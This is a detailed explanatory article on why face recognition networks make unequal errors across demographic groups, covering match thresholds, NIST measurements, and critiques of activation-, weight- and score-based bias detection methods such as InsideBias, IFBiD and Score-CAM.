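# Differences between demographic groups inside face recognition networks

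## How face recognition networks work and how their errors differ by group

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces to establish who someone is. It takes two forms. One-to-one verification compares two photographs, such as a passport picture and one taken of the traveller at a gate, to decide whether they show the same person. One-to-many search compares one photograph with every entry in a database. Since the mid-2010s, nearly all systems have done both with deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs.

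Recent systems are very accurate on good photographs, but they still make more errors on some groups than on others. False matches are more common for women than for men, for people born in West Africa or East Asia than for people born in Eastern Europe, and for old people than for young adults. Researchers have looked inside the networks for differences that accompany these unequal errors, such as how strongly parts of a network respond to faces from different groups. Such differences are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that they cause the errors, partly because of how a network turns a photograph into a decision.

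### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system first finds the face in the photograph. It then rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are at standard positions, and crops it to a small square around the face.

This square goes into a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one grid of numbers into another. A unit in the first layer covers a patch of a few pixels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Its output, called its activation, is this sum, usually with negative values replaced by zero. Applying the same weights across the whole image produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge between dark and light. Each later layer repeats the operation on the maps from the layer before it, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Some of these patterns look like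 the corner of an eye, but many have no name, because the weights are set by training and not chosen by an engineer.

The last layer outputs the embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Biometric engineers also call it a template (Grother 2026, *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST). The numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a "face space", where less similar faces are farther apart.

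To compare two photographs, the system typically computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) each have length 3 and their products add up to 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change its scores, so (2, 4, 4) gets the same scores as (1, 2, 2). This matters for any theory that traces errors to weak activations.

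Finally, the system treats the two photographs as the same person if their similarity score is at or above a threshold. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy, trading false matches against missed matches. A score has meaning only within the system that produced it, because each developer uses its own scale. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also warns against reading a score as the probability of a match.

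### How training arranges the faces

Training brings the embeddings of one person's photographs close together, most often with a margin loss, of which ArcFace is the best-known example. During training, the network has an extra layer that holds one reference direction for every person in the training set. For each photograph, this layer computes the angle θ between the embedding and the right person's reference direction, along with the angles to everybody else's. An ordinary classification loss is small once the right person's direction is clearly the nearest. ArcFace makes the task harder by replacing cos θ with cos(θ + m), where m is a fixed margin. With a margin of 20 degrees, a photograph that lies 40 degrees from the right person's direction counts as if it lay 60 degrees away. To reduce the loss, training has to pull each person's photographs closer together and push other people's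 further away. After training, engineers discard the reference directions and keep the network that makes the embeddings.

The training rule does not refer to demographic groups. It acts only on people in the training set, and almost none of the system's users are in that set, so how well the network separates users depends on how well the learned patterns carry over to new faces. If the training set held few people from some group, training rarely pushed such faces apart, and different people from that group may end up close together in face space (crowding). ArcFace networks make unequal errors across ethnic groups, but a shortage of training data from some groups is only one possible reason.

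### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A verification system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. When NIST estimates the FMR, it pairs people of the same sex, similar age and the same ethnicity, because almost any system can distinguish an old man from a young woman.

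A single threshold can produce different error rates in two groups. Suppose that in group A, scores average 0.00 for different-person pairs and 0.65 for same-person pairs, while in group B they average 0.05 and 0.70. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 160 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
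| 0.40 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.62% | 0.13% |
| 0.45 | 1 in 294,000 | 1 in 31,600 | 2.3% | 0.62% |

At a threshold of 0.40, group B has about seven times as many false matches as group A and about a fifth as many false non-matches, so which group the system treats worse depends on the type of error. The false-match ratio also varies with the threshold, from under five at 0.30 to over nine at 0.45, because a small shift in scores changes the ratio more the further out in the tail the threshold lies. Two studies of the same network can therefore report quite different error gaps (differences between groups at one shared threshold) and both be right.

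In this example, a separate threshold for each group would remove the difference entirely, because group B at 0.45 has the same two error rates as group A at 0.40. Real systems seldom have that option because, as NIST notes, they usually cannot be reconfigured according to who is in the photograph. *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2020 which found that the best threshold differs between subgroups.

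Some gaps involve more than a shift in scores. The review by Singh and colleagues also describes a 2020 study in which photographs of different women scored as more alike than those of different men, while photographs of the same woman scored as less alike than those of the same man. The two score distributions are therefore closer together for women, and no threshold can give women the men's error rates. By contrast, Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition*, report a study with results similar to those in the table, with more false matches for African-American faces and more false non-matches for Caucasian faces. A difference inside the network that explains a shift in scores may not explain why the two distributions are closer together for one group.

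### How large the gap is now

The most authoritative measurements come from NIST, which tests algorithms that developers submit. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the first large study on demographics, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from operational government databases. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3.

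The pattern still held in the newest official account, which Grother presented in June 2026. At a single threshold, a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from differences in age and sex, but among men aged 20 to 35, the rates for pairs from the same country still vary about fifteenfold between countries.

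These figures are for a single algorithm, and the order of the groups varies between algorithms. Some Chinese algorithms produce few false matches on Chinese faces, as Grother shows with one that CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Some of them make more false matches in Europe, according to an earlier NIST summary. The problem also appears in products that NIST has not tested. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, benchmarked five commercial cloud services and found lower accuracy for Asian women.

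Even a low false match rate (FMR) can produce frequent false matches in a database search. If an algorithm compares a photograph with N database entries one at a time, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. For a database of 500 people, all from the searched person's own group, an FMR of 1 in 16,000 gives at least one false match in about 3% of searches, while an FMR of 1 in 200 does so in about 92%. The formula does not hold for search algorithms that do not work entry by entry.

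The make-up of the database also distorts comparisons between groups. In one search test that NIST reports, an algorithm returned a false match from the same group in 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 of 1,300 for Eastern European men, a difference of around 80 times. But the database held about five and a half times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, which created more chances for a false match. Adjusting for this reduces the difference to about 15 times. Most false matches in the test were between people of the same group, and false matches across groups were generally at least ten times rarer.

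False non-match rates differ less between groups than false match rates do, and in a different pattern, with age standing out. With a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, Grother reports that searches ten years later missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose database photograph dated from their early teens. Accuracy was best between the ages of 30 and 60, and men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years. Some of the causes of false non-matches lie outside the network. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these errors depend strongly on photographic quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody has adjusted for a very tall person, raises the FNMR for those people. False match gaps appear even in pristine portraits, so they are the more promising place to look for a cause inside the network. A study of internal differences that reports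 only overall accuracy mixes the two kinds of error.

### Recognition and gender classification

Much public discussion of "biased face recognition" rests on studies of other tasks, such as gender classification. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a single photograph. It doesn't compare embeddings or use a matching threshold, so it has no FMR or FNMR. NIST lists confusing face "analysis" with face "recognition" among the faults in coverage of the topic.

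Confusion between face recognition and gender classification also appears in the research literature. Kotwal and Marcel limit their review to face recognition, but their evidence on skin tone includes results from *Gender Shades*, which tested gender classifiers. The same caution applies to studies of activations. Singh and colleagues single out *InsideBias* (2021) for examining how a model represents information instead of how well it performs, but its best-known face results come from gender classifiers.

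Training rewards a gender classifier for discarding the features that distinguish one woman from another, but rewards a face recognition network for keeping them. Both may have similar early layers that detect edges and textures, so a finding about one can suggest what to look for in the other. However, results from gender classifiers cannot replace measurements on recognition networks.

### The test sets and their labels

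NIST treats each algorithm as a black box and protects the developer's secrets, so its tests don't show how the networks work internally. NIST also doesn't release its photographs. Knott and colleagues object that independent experts can't check them for confounds, and that acceptance of the figures rests on NIST's reputation. Researchers studying internal differences instead use networks with public weights and public test sets, three of which appear very often.

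The Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) dataset sorts its photographs into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups. Kotwal and Marcel summarise a 2019 study on RFW in which error rates for African faces were nearly double those for Caucasian faces, even after training on racially balanced data. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) splits four similar groups by gender, making eight. DiveFace also splits by gender but has only three ethnic groups. Indian faces have their own category in RFW and BFW, but DiveFace groups them with faces from sub-Saharan Africa.

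Demographic labels record how the makers of a data set sorted photographs, and the sorting does not follow any agreed biological or social boundary. Kotwal and Marcel found that the literature uses the terms inconsistently, with "race" and "ethnicity" treated as interchangeable and "Asian" often meaning only East Asian. NIST avoids some of these problems by using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, in countries with little recent migration between continents. The proxy is still rough. NIST gives the example of Nigeria, where the largest ethnic group, the Hausa, makes up 30% of the population.

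Labels of this kind can show that a network makes more errors, or responds differently, on photographs with one label than on photographs with another. They cannot show which property of the faces is responsible, such as skin tone, bone structure, hairstyle or make-up. They also don't capture differences among faces with the same label, which may be as large as those between labels. And since people in different places and professions tend to have different kinds of photographs taken of them, a difference between labels may reflect how the photographs were taken as much as the faces themselves. Kotwal and Marcel cite a 2023 study of RFW, BFW and a third dataset which concluded that equal numbers of people and images are not enough, because brightness and head pose must match too.

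Test set size is another limit, because a set with a few thousand different-person pairs per group would be expected to produce less than one false match per group at a rate of 1 in 16,000. Academic studies therefore tend to use much looser thresholds than border control does, and the table above shows how much the gap between groups can change between these thresholds.

### Four tests of an explanation

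An internal difference *tracks* the error gap between groups if the two vary together, and *explains* the gap if changing the difference changes the gap. Tracking is weaker evidence of explanation than it appears, and four tests help distinguish the two.

A measure passes an ordering test if it ranks all the groups correctly, from fewest errors to most. Many studies report only that some measure is highest for white faces, which also have the lowest error rate. With four groups, a measure unrelated to errors would rank the group with the lowest error rate first a quarter of the time by chance, but it would rank all four correctly only once in 24 times. The test must also specify the type of error, because a group can have the most false matches and the fewest false non-matches.

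A measured difference between groups may come from the photographs. Dim lighting, for example, changes a network's activations and also raises error rates. To test for this, researchers can match the images for brightness, pose and quality and check whether the difference persists. They can also generate synthetic faces and vary one property at a time, a method Knott and colleagues mention as a complement to ordinary test sets. Neither method fully isolates the effect of group. Kotwal and Marcel describe tests at a US government-supported facility in which skin reflectance predicted performance better than race did. The reflectance a camera records depends partly on the person and partly on the lighting, so matching images on it removes some of the effect under study.

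Even a difference that passes both tests may be a by-product. The decisive test is intervention, in which researchers alter the internal difference, by retraining the network or by editing activations or embeddings, and measure the gap again. Any such change shifts the similarity scores, so researchers should measure the gap before and after at the same overall false match rate. In the worked example, changing the threshold alone moved the ratio of false match rates from under five to over nine. Researchers should also report results for each group separately, because a gap can close when the favoured group's results get worse.

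The last step is to test whether the explanation holds in other networks. Researchers who examine thousands of units in one network will find some that line up with its errors by chance. A real explanation should also predict the gap in networks that weren't used to find it, preferably ones with a different pattern of errors. The Chinese algorithms in NIST's tests would be a demanding case. If weak activations cause false matches, a network that does well on Chinese faces and poorly on European ones should respond weakly to European faces. The weights of these commercial algorithms are closed, so researchers have to build the equivalent themselves by training open networks on different populations.

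## How strongly the network responds to each group

The simplest internal difference is that the same layer may output larger numbers for faces from one group than for faces from another. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) proposed using this difference to detect biased networks. They reasoned that a network trained mostly on one group learns features that suit that group, so other faces produce weaker activations, especially in the last layers. They suggest that these weak activations "may be the cause of biased performances", but their experiments can only test whether activation correlates with accuracy.

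### The activation ratio

Engineers call each set of weights that a layer applies across the image a filter, and the map it produces a feature map. InsideBias first averages each feature map over all its positions. For feature map i, with n₁ rows and n₂ columns, the average is

Āᵢ = (1 / n₁n₂) Σₓ Σᵧ Aᵢ(x, y)

This step discards the location of the response, which activation maps keep. The method then takes the largest average in the layer:

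λ = maxᵢ Āᵢ

If a layer has three feature maps with averages of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.6, its λ is 2.6. Serna and colleagues use the maximum because earlier work on visualising networks observed that strong activations usually go with features that discriminate well. A mean over all the feature maps would dilute the strong response of such a feature with many weak ones.

The next step is to average λ over the photographs of each group. Layers differ in the typical size of their activations, so to compare layers the method divides each layer's λ by the largest λ in any layer:

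λ′ = λ / (largest λ across layers)

Plotted from the first layer to the last, these normalised values show at what depth the groups diverge. The verdict on a network comes from a second division, applied to the unnormalised values in a single layer, preferably the last:

Λ = (λ of the group with the lowest value) / (λ of the group with the highest value)

The activation ratio Λ equals 1 if all groups activate the layer equally, and the method classifies a network as biased if Λ falls below a threshold τ. The ratio does not show which group activates the layer most. It can also miss differences between groups. The largest average may come from a different filter for each photograph, so two groups can have the same λ even if the network responds to them with entirely different filters.

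### From coloured digits to faces

The final version of *InsideBias* introduces the idea with coloured handwritten digits, where researchers can set the amount of bias. Each digit has a typical colour, and the less its colour varies, the better colour predicts the digit. A network trained on such images learns to use colour as well as shape. In *IFBiD*, a follow-up from the same Madrid laboratory (Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2021), all the digit networks exceeded 99% accuracy in training. On digits with random colours, however, average accuracy was about 84% for the networks trained with the weakest link between colour and digit, and under 45% for those trained with the strongest.

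The digits are an imperfect model of the problem with faces. Colour misleads the digit network because it predicted the right answer during training. In the face experiments, each ethnic group contains equal numbers of men and women, so ethnicity does not predict gender. The bias there comes from a shortage of examples, which a method that detects misleading cues may or may not detect.

Serna and colleagues trained their face networks to classify gender, using two designs. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. Each network learned from 18,000 photographs from DiveFace. For a biased network, 90% of the photographs came from one of the three ethnic groups and 5% from each of the others. For a balanced network, each group supplied a third. There were six biased networks, one for each combination of design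 and favoured group, and two balanced ones, one for each design.

Serna and colleagues then computed the activation ratio on 15 photographs, an average of five per group. The biased networks had ratios from 0.69 to 0.90, and the balanced networks had 0.93 and 0.99. All the networks classified the 15 photographs correctly with a confidence close to 1.000, so their outputs did not reveal the bias. Serna and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage, because an auditor could find a biased network with a handful of easy photographs instead of a test set of thousands.

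The same result is some evidence against the idea that weak activations cause errors, because the disfavoured groups had weaker activations on these photographs but no errors. Weak activations might still leave less margin for error on harder photographs, but confidence scores this close to 1 are a poor measure of that margin because they barely change however far the network is from changing its answer.

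The gap between biased and balanced networks is also narrow. A single threshold for both designs has to lie between 0.90 and 0.93, and that range comes from the same eight networks an auditor would use to choose the threshold.

### Lining up activation and accuracy

If activation tracks accuracy, ranking the groups by either measure should give the same order. In the final version of *InsideBias*, the favoured group has the highest activation and the highest accuracy in all six biased networks. If one of the three groups were picked at random for each network, the chance of picking the favoured group all six times would be 1 in 729, though the six results are not fully independent because they share the same 15 photographs.

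The agreement disappears for the other two groups. In the printed table, their order by activation matches their order by accuracy in three of the six networks. One row of the table contains a misprint, because the three accuracies for the VGG network that favours African and Indian faces average 94.68%, not the printed 94.16%. The printed average and standard deviation both fit an accuracy of 92.60% for East Asian faces, so the printed accuracy for that group is probably wrong. With that correction, the orders match in four of the six networks, but four or more matches would occur by chance about a third of the time. The comparison is also rough, since the accuracies come from 18,000 photographs and the activations from 15.

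An earlier version of the paper provides a second check. In that version, each biased network was trained on only one group, and each balanced network used either a smaller or a larger training set. The plain design is a convolutional network (CNN) with eight convolutional layers. Each table cell gives the values for East Asian faces, then African and Indian faces, then European faces.

| Network and training photographs | Accuracy on each group (%) | Activation for each group | Activation ratio |
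|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, East Asian only | 95.0 / 89.3 / 90.4 | 2.78 / 3.15 / 2.59 | 0.82 |
| CNN, African and Indian only | 91.9 / 96.1 / 94.0 | 2.37 / 2.75 / 2.59 | 0.86 |
| CNN, European only | 78.6 / 87.8 / 94.3 | 2.43 / 2.35 / 2.81 | 0.83 |
| ResNet, East Asian only | 95.9 / 91.1 / 91.8 | 2.41 / 2.20 / 2.14 | 0.88 |
| ResNet, African and Indian only | 91.1 / 97.3 / 93.1 | 2.34 / 2.88 / 2.76 | 0.81 |
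| ResNet, European only | 89.0 / 94.8 / 97.1 | 2.03 / 2.11 / 2.29 | 0.89 |
| CNN, balanced, 18,000 | 94.8 / 95.7 / 95.3 | 2.49 / 2.67 / 2.51 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, balanced, 18,000 | 95.5 / 95.4 / 96.1 | 2.33 / 2.32 / 2.34 | 0.99 |
| CNN, balanced, 54,000 | 96.5 / 96.8 / 97.5 | 2.68 / 2.82 / 2.92 | 0.92 |
| ResNet, balanced, 54,000 | 97.5 / 97.4 / 98.2 | 2.34 / 2.19 / 2.36 | 0.93 |

Here the favoured group has the highest activation in five of the six biased networks. The exception is the CNN trained on East Asian faces, which responds most strongly to African and Indian faces, the group on which it is least accurate. Its activation ratio of 0.82 correctly indicates bias, but using the highest activation to identify the favoured group would give the wrong answer. The three groups rank in the same order by activation and accuracy in only three of the six networks.

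The size of the ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap. The CNN trained on European faces has a gap of almost 16 percentage points between its best and worst group, yet the ResNet trained on African and Indian faces, with a gap of about 6 points, has a slightly lower ratio. Among the balanced ResNets, going from 18,000 to 54,000 training photographs lowers the ratio from 0.99 to 0.93, a drop twice the width of the interval that must contain the threshold. The accuracy gap stays below one point.

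Serna and colleagues also plotted activations layer by layer, this time using 18,000 test photographs. The biased networks showed the largest differences between groups in their last layers. In the first layers, African and Indian faces produced considerably weaker activations than other faces, even in networks trained only on African and Indian faces, which were most accurate on those faces. Serna and colleagues concluded that weak activation in early layers does not necessarily mean low accuracy, because strong activation in later layers can compensate. Brightness may explain the early difference, since darker pixels can produce smaller outputs in the first layer regardless of what the network has learned. The experiment did not match the photographs for brightness, so it cannot separate this effect from others.

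### A test on 6,000 networks

The most demanding test of InsideBias came from the same laboratory. For *IFBiD*, Serna and colleagues trained 36,000 small gender classifiers, each on one ethnic group from DiveFace, and set aside 6,000 of them for testing. The classifiers were clearly biased whichever group they were trained on. Those trained on Asian faces, for example, correctly classified the gender of 89.5% of Asian faces, 82.9% of Caucasian faces and 81.5% of faces in the paper's "Black" group, which also includes Indian faces.

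InsideBias was tested on the 6,000 test networks, 2,000 of each type, using 60 photographs, four times as many as in the original demonstration. It detected 86% of the networks biased towards Black faces, 23% of those biased towards Asian faces and 3% of those biased towards Caucasian faces. Overall, it detected 37%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three types.

The paper does not explain how activations were converted into a verdict for each type of bias. If the verdict was the group with the strongest activation, the figures would mean that Black faces usually activated the last layer most, whichever group the network had learned from. The CNN trained on East Asian faces in the earlier experiment behaved this way. If the verdict instead depended on a threshold for the ratio, that threshold did not work for these networks. Either way, the result from the first six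 biased networks does not hold in a much larger set with the same task, the same source of photographs and a similar kind of bias.

### What the size of an activation means

A more basic problem with comparing activations is that a network's units have no fixed scale, so two networks can give the same output for every photograph and still have different activation ratios.

Replacing a unit's negative sums with zero is an operation called ReLU. For any positive number c,

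ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z)

An engineer can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and its offset by c, which makes its activations c times larger, and divide its outgoing weights by c. The next layer receives the same input as before, so nothing downstream changes. In a convolutional network, a whole filter can be rescaled in the same way. ResNet's shortcuts require some filters to be rescaled together, but they don't prevent rescaling.

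Suppose the last layer has two filters. The first has an average activation of 2.8 for faces from group P and 2.0 for faces from group Q, and the second has 1.0 and 1.5. The largest averages are 2.8 for P and 2.0 for Q, which gives an activation ratio of 0.71 with P ahead. Rescaling only the second filter changes the result:

| Scale of the second filter | λ, group P | λ, group Q | Activation ratio |
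|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| ×1.87 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| ×3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.67 |

All three versions of the network make the same decisions and the same errors, but InsideBias would call one unbiased and find that the other two favour different groups. Its ratio cancels out a change only when every filter in the layer changes by the same factor. When filters change separately, the maximum moves from one filter to another, and the result can change.

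Training determines these scales, and networks with the same design, starting procedure and training rule may well end up with comparable ones. Activation could then carry some information within a set of similar networks, which would fit the agreement on the favoured group in the original experiment. But an auditor usually has only one network, from an outside developer, and no similar networks to compare it with. A developer could also rescale a few filters and pass the audit without changing any of the network's decisions.

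The size of activations matters even less directly for face recognition, because the network distinguishes two people by the difference between their activation patterns. A filter that responds strongly and equally to every face in a group raises λ a great deal but doesn't help the network tell those faces apart. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, so if the last step only multiplied activations by weights, scaling down all of a face's activations equally would not change its scores.

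Weak activations could still cause false matches if the last step also adds a fixed offset to every embedding. Imagine an offset of length 1, plus a part of length s that depends on the face and lies at right angles to the offset. If the face-dependent parts of two different people are at right angles to each other, their similarity is

1 / (1 + s²)

The score for two different people is 0.10 with s = 3 and 0.20 with s = 2. Weaker activations make the shared offset a larger part of the embedding, so the embeddings of different people are more similar. Two photographs of one person also score higher. If their face-dependent parts have a similarity of 0.70, the score rises from 0.73 to 0.76 as s falls from 3 to 2. A group with weak activations would then have more false matches and fewer false non-matches. This mechanism is hypothetical, and experiments on gender classifiers cannot test it.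 A test would require removing or resizing the offset in a real recognition network and measuring both error rates again.

### Detecting bias from weights

The result of a test based on activations depends on which photographs the auditor chooses. Serna and colleagues illustrate this problem with a gender classifier that gives a white man a confidence of 0.99 and a Black man 0.87. The Black man is wearing glasses, and in a photograph without them his score is also 0.99. IFBiD ("inference-free bias detection") avoids this problem by examining only the network's weights.

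The method trains a second network, the detector, on the weights of thousands of networks whose bias is known. This is difficult mainly because training starts from random weights, so similar filters appear in different places in different networks. The detector therefore applies the same operations to every filter in a layer and keeps the strongest response, wherever it occurs. It then combines the results from all the layers to identify the bias.

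On the digit networks, the detector distinguished very high from very low colour bias with more than 99% accuracy. It sorted networks into four levels of bias with just over 70% accuracy, where guessing would get 25%. On the gender classifiers, it identified the training group about 83% of the time, detecting 95% of the networks biased towards Asian faces and 79% of each of the other two types. A standard classifier that received all of the roughly 97,000 weights as one long list averaged about 42%, so accounting for the shifting position of filters made a large difference.

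These results show that the choice of training group leaves a recognisable trace in the weights. They don't show whether the detector found the part of the trace that makes the network unequal, because in this collection a network's training group and its pattern of errors always go together. The gender collection also contains no balanced networks, so the detector was never tested on distinguishing a biased network from a fair one. The rescaling problem remains too, since rescaling a filter changes the weights without changing what the network does.

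Applying IFBiD to face recognition would take a lot of computation. The detector works only on networks with exactly the same design as the networks it learned from, and the gender experiment used 10,000 training networks for each type of bias. Those networks had about 100,000 weights each, while face recognition networks often have tens of millions. *IFBiD* (Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2022), a workshop presentation of the method, describes extending it to face recognition as an unsolved challenge.

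### Detecting bias from scores

Other successors do apply to face recognition, but they measure the network's similarity scores instead of its activations. Rescaling cannot affect these measures because it leaves every score unchanged. *Measuring Bias in AI Models* (DeAlcala, Serna and colleagues, 2023) introduced N-Sigma, which expresses the difference between groups as a number of standard deviations. Physicists use the same convention to state how far a measurement is from what chance would produce.

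A difference in average scores may have little to do with errors, which occur in the tails of the distributions. Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, found this weakness in an index by Kotwal and Marcel that compares whole score distributions. The index did not reliably detect the groups' unequal error rates on accurate systems, including some submitted to NIST. It also merged same-person and different-person scores, so one set could mask a difference in the other.

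Their replacement, the Comprehensive Equity Index, treats the two sets separately and splits each at a chosen percentile into a tail and a centre. For each group i it then computes

Sᵢ = w_tail · D(tailᵢ, mean tail) + w_centre · D(centreᵢ, mean centre)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The mean is taken over all groups, and the two weights add to 1. The index subtracts a scaled average of Sᵢ from 1, so higher values indicate a fairer system. A stricter variant uses only the group that differs most. In earlier work, Solano and colleagues split the scores at the 95th percentile and gave the tail 80% of the weight. Their automated version places the split N standard deviations from the mean and derives the weights from how heavy the tails are.

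Even the 95th percentile is far from the threshold of a strict system. At a false match rate of 1 in 16,000, only about 1 in 800 of the different-person scores in the top 5% would be a false match. The index therefore relies mostly on scores that are not errors, but this gives it a larger and steadier sample. A gap measured on only a handful of false matches may come from a few poor photographs. But a score distribution cannot show what inside the network produced it.

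### Activations again in 2026

In July 2026, the Madrid group returned to studying activations in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection* (Serna, Morales and Fierrez, 2026). They combined an extended InsideBias, now called ActivationBias, with an extended IFBiD and a new method for the layer before the final classification. They trained and evaluated more than 127,000 networks.

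ActivationBias replaces the ratio with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks activations from two groups together and tests whether one group tends to rank higher than expected by chance. For 15 photographs, this is better than a fixed threshold because it accounts for how much activations vary within a group. Rescaling a single filter also doesn't affect its result, since multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change the ranks. Rescaling individual filters could still change the result if the test used the maximum over several filters. With enough photographs, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, so a significant result does not show that the difference matters for errors.

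In these experiments, the activation gap between groups shrank smoothly as the training data approached balance. This is better evidence that the training mix affects the gap than a comparison between two extremes, because a chance difference would be unlikely to follow the mix step by step. But changing the mix alters everything the network learns, including its weights, its activations and its accuracy on each group. The activation gap and the accuracy gap can therefore shrink together without one causing the other.

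Serna and colleagues again used gender classifiers and coloured digits. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the activation ratio on face recognition networks, so its relation to false matches and false non-matches remains unmeasured.

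## Which parts of the face the network responds to

The activation ratio averages each feature map over all its positions, so it can't show whether a network responds to the eyes in one group and the mouth in another. Activation maps keep the positions and colour a photograph according to how much each region contributes to the network's output. Researchers have compared these maps between groups to see whether networks use different parts of the face, and whether that is related to the errors.

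### Making an activation map

Most activation maps belong to a family called class activation maps (CAM). These start from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last, and add them up with a weight for each:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is feature map k and αₖ is its importance for a chosen output. The ReLU removes regions that count against that output. The result is a coarse grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. In an ArcFace network the last grid has 7 × 7 cells for a photograph of 112 × 112 pixels, so fine distinctions between neighbouring parts of the face are unreliable.

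The methods differ in how they obtain αₖ. The original CAM takes it from the weights of the final layer, which works only for certain network designs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the feature map increased slightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, argue that gradients are a poor guide to importance. They give an example in which the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight did least to raise the output.

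Score-CAM measures the importance of each feature map by testing how it affects the network's output. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by them, which darkens the regions where the feature map is weak. It then runs the masked photograph through the network and records how much higher the output is than for a baseline image. After repeating this for every feature map, it converts the increases into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each increase and dividing by the total. For example, if there were only two feature maps and they raised the output by 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

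Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with Grad-CAM on 2,000 photographs of objects by blanking the half of each picture that each method's map ranked lowest. The classifier's score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM, so Score-CAM was better at finding the regions the classifier needed.

A classifier outputs a score for each class, but a trained face recognition network outputs only an embedding. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) point out in *Frequency Matters* that neither Grad-CAM nor Score-CAM applies to face recognition without changes. Researchers have to choose another number to explain, and a single number from the embedding would be a bad choice. Rotating all embeddings together changes their individual numbers but not the cosine similarities between them, so a single number has no fixed relation to the network's decisions.

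Score-CAM also has the activation ratio's rescaling problem. It rescales each mask, so its weights don't depend on a filter's scale, but its final sum uses the original feature maps. Tripling a filter's scale therefore triples its contribution to the map, although the network's decisions stay the same. Grad-CAM avoids this because the gradient becomes three times smaller, which cancels the change.

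### Networks trained on one group

*Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (Nagpal, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large comparison of face regions. Psychologists have long known that people recognise faces of their own race and age more easily than other faces. To find out whether networks do the same, Nagpal and colleagues ran 24 experiments on race and 12 on age, using four networks. They trained the smallest, LightCNN-9, from scratch. The other three (LightCNN-29, ResNet50 and SENet50) had already been trained on millions of photographs.

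For race, one LightCNN-9 was trained on white faces and another on Black faces. At a false match rate of 1%, the network trained on white faces accepted 79.2% of same-person pairs of white faces and 34.3% of same-person pairs of Black faces. The network trained on Black faces accepted 84.3% of the Black pairs and 28.9% of the white pairs.

In the network trained on white faces, the class activation maps were strongest around the eyes, with some response along the edge of the face. In the network trained on Black faces, they were strongest around the nose, lips, cheekbones and chin. Nagpal and colleagues compare this difference with a 1975 study in which white participants described faces by features such as eye colour and hair, while Black participants relied more on other features.

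However, the two networks' training photographs differed in more than race. The white faces came from CMU Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection of about 44,000 photographs of 336 people, taken under varied lighting. The Black faces came from MORPH, with about 52,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people. The first network therefore learned from about 130 photographs of each person, and the second from about five. Either the number of people or the number of photographs per person could change which regions of the face are useful.

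To rule out an effect of the data sets, Nagpal and colleagues also tested both networks on white faces from RFW. The network trained on Black faces again did worse, but by only about 22%, compared with a fall from 79.2% to 28.9% on Multi-PIE. The photographs therefore probably caused some of the original gap, although RFW may have narrowed the gap by being hard for both networks.

A second kind of map in the same paper superimposes the responses of the last convolutional layer on the photograph without weighting them for a particular person. In these maps, the network trained on white faces responded to the whole face, especially its boundary, while the one trained on Black faces responded to the lips and the area above the eyes. These results differ from those of the first kind of map, so the regions that seem to matter depend partly on the method.

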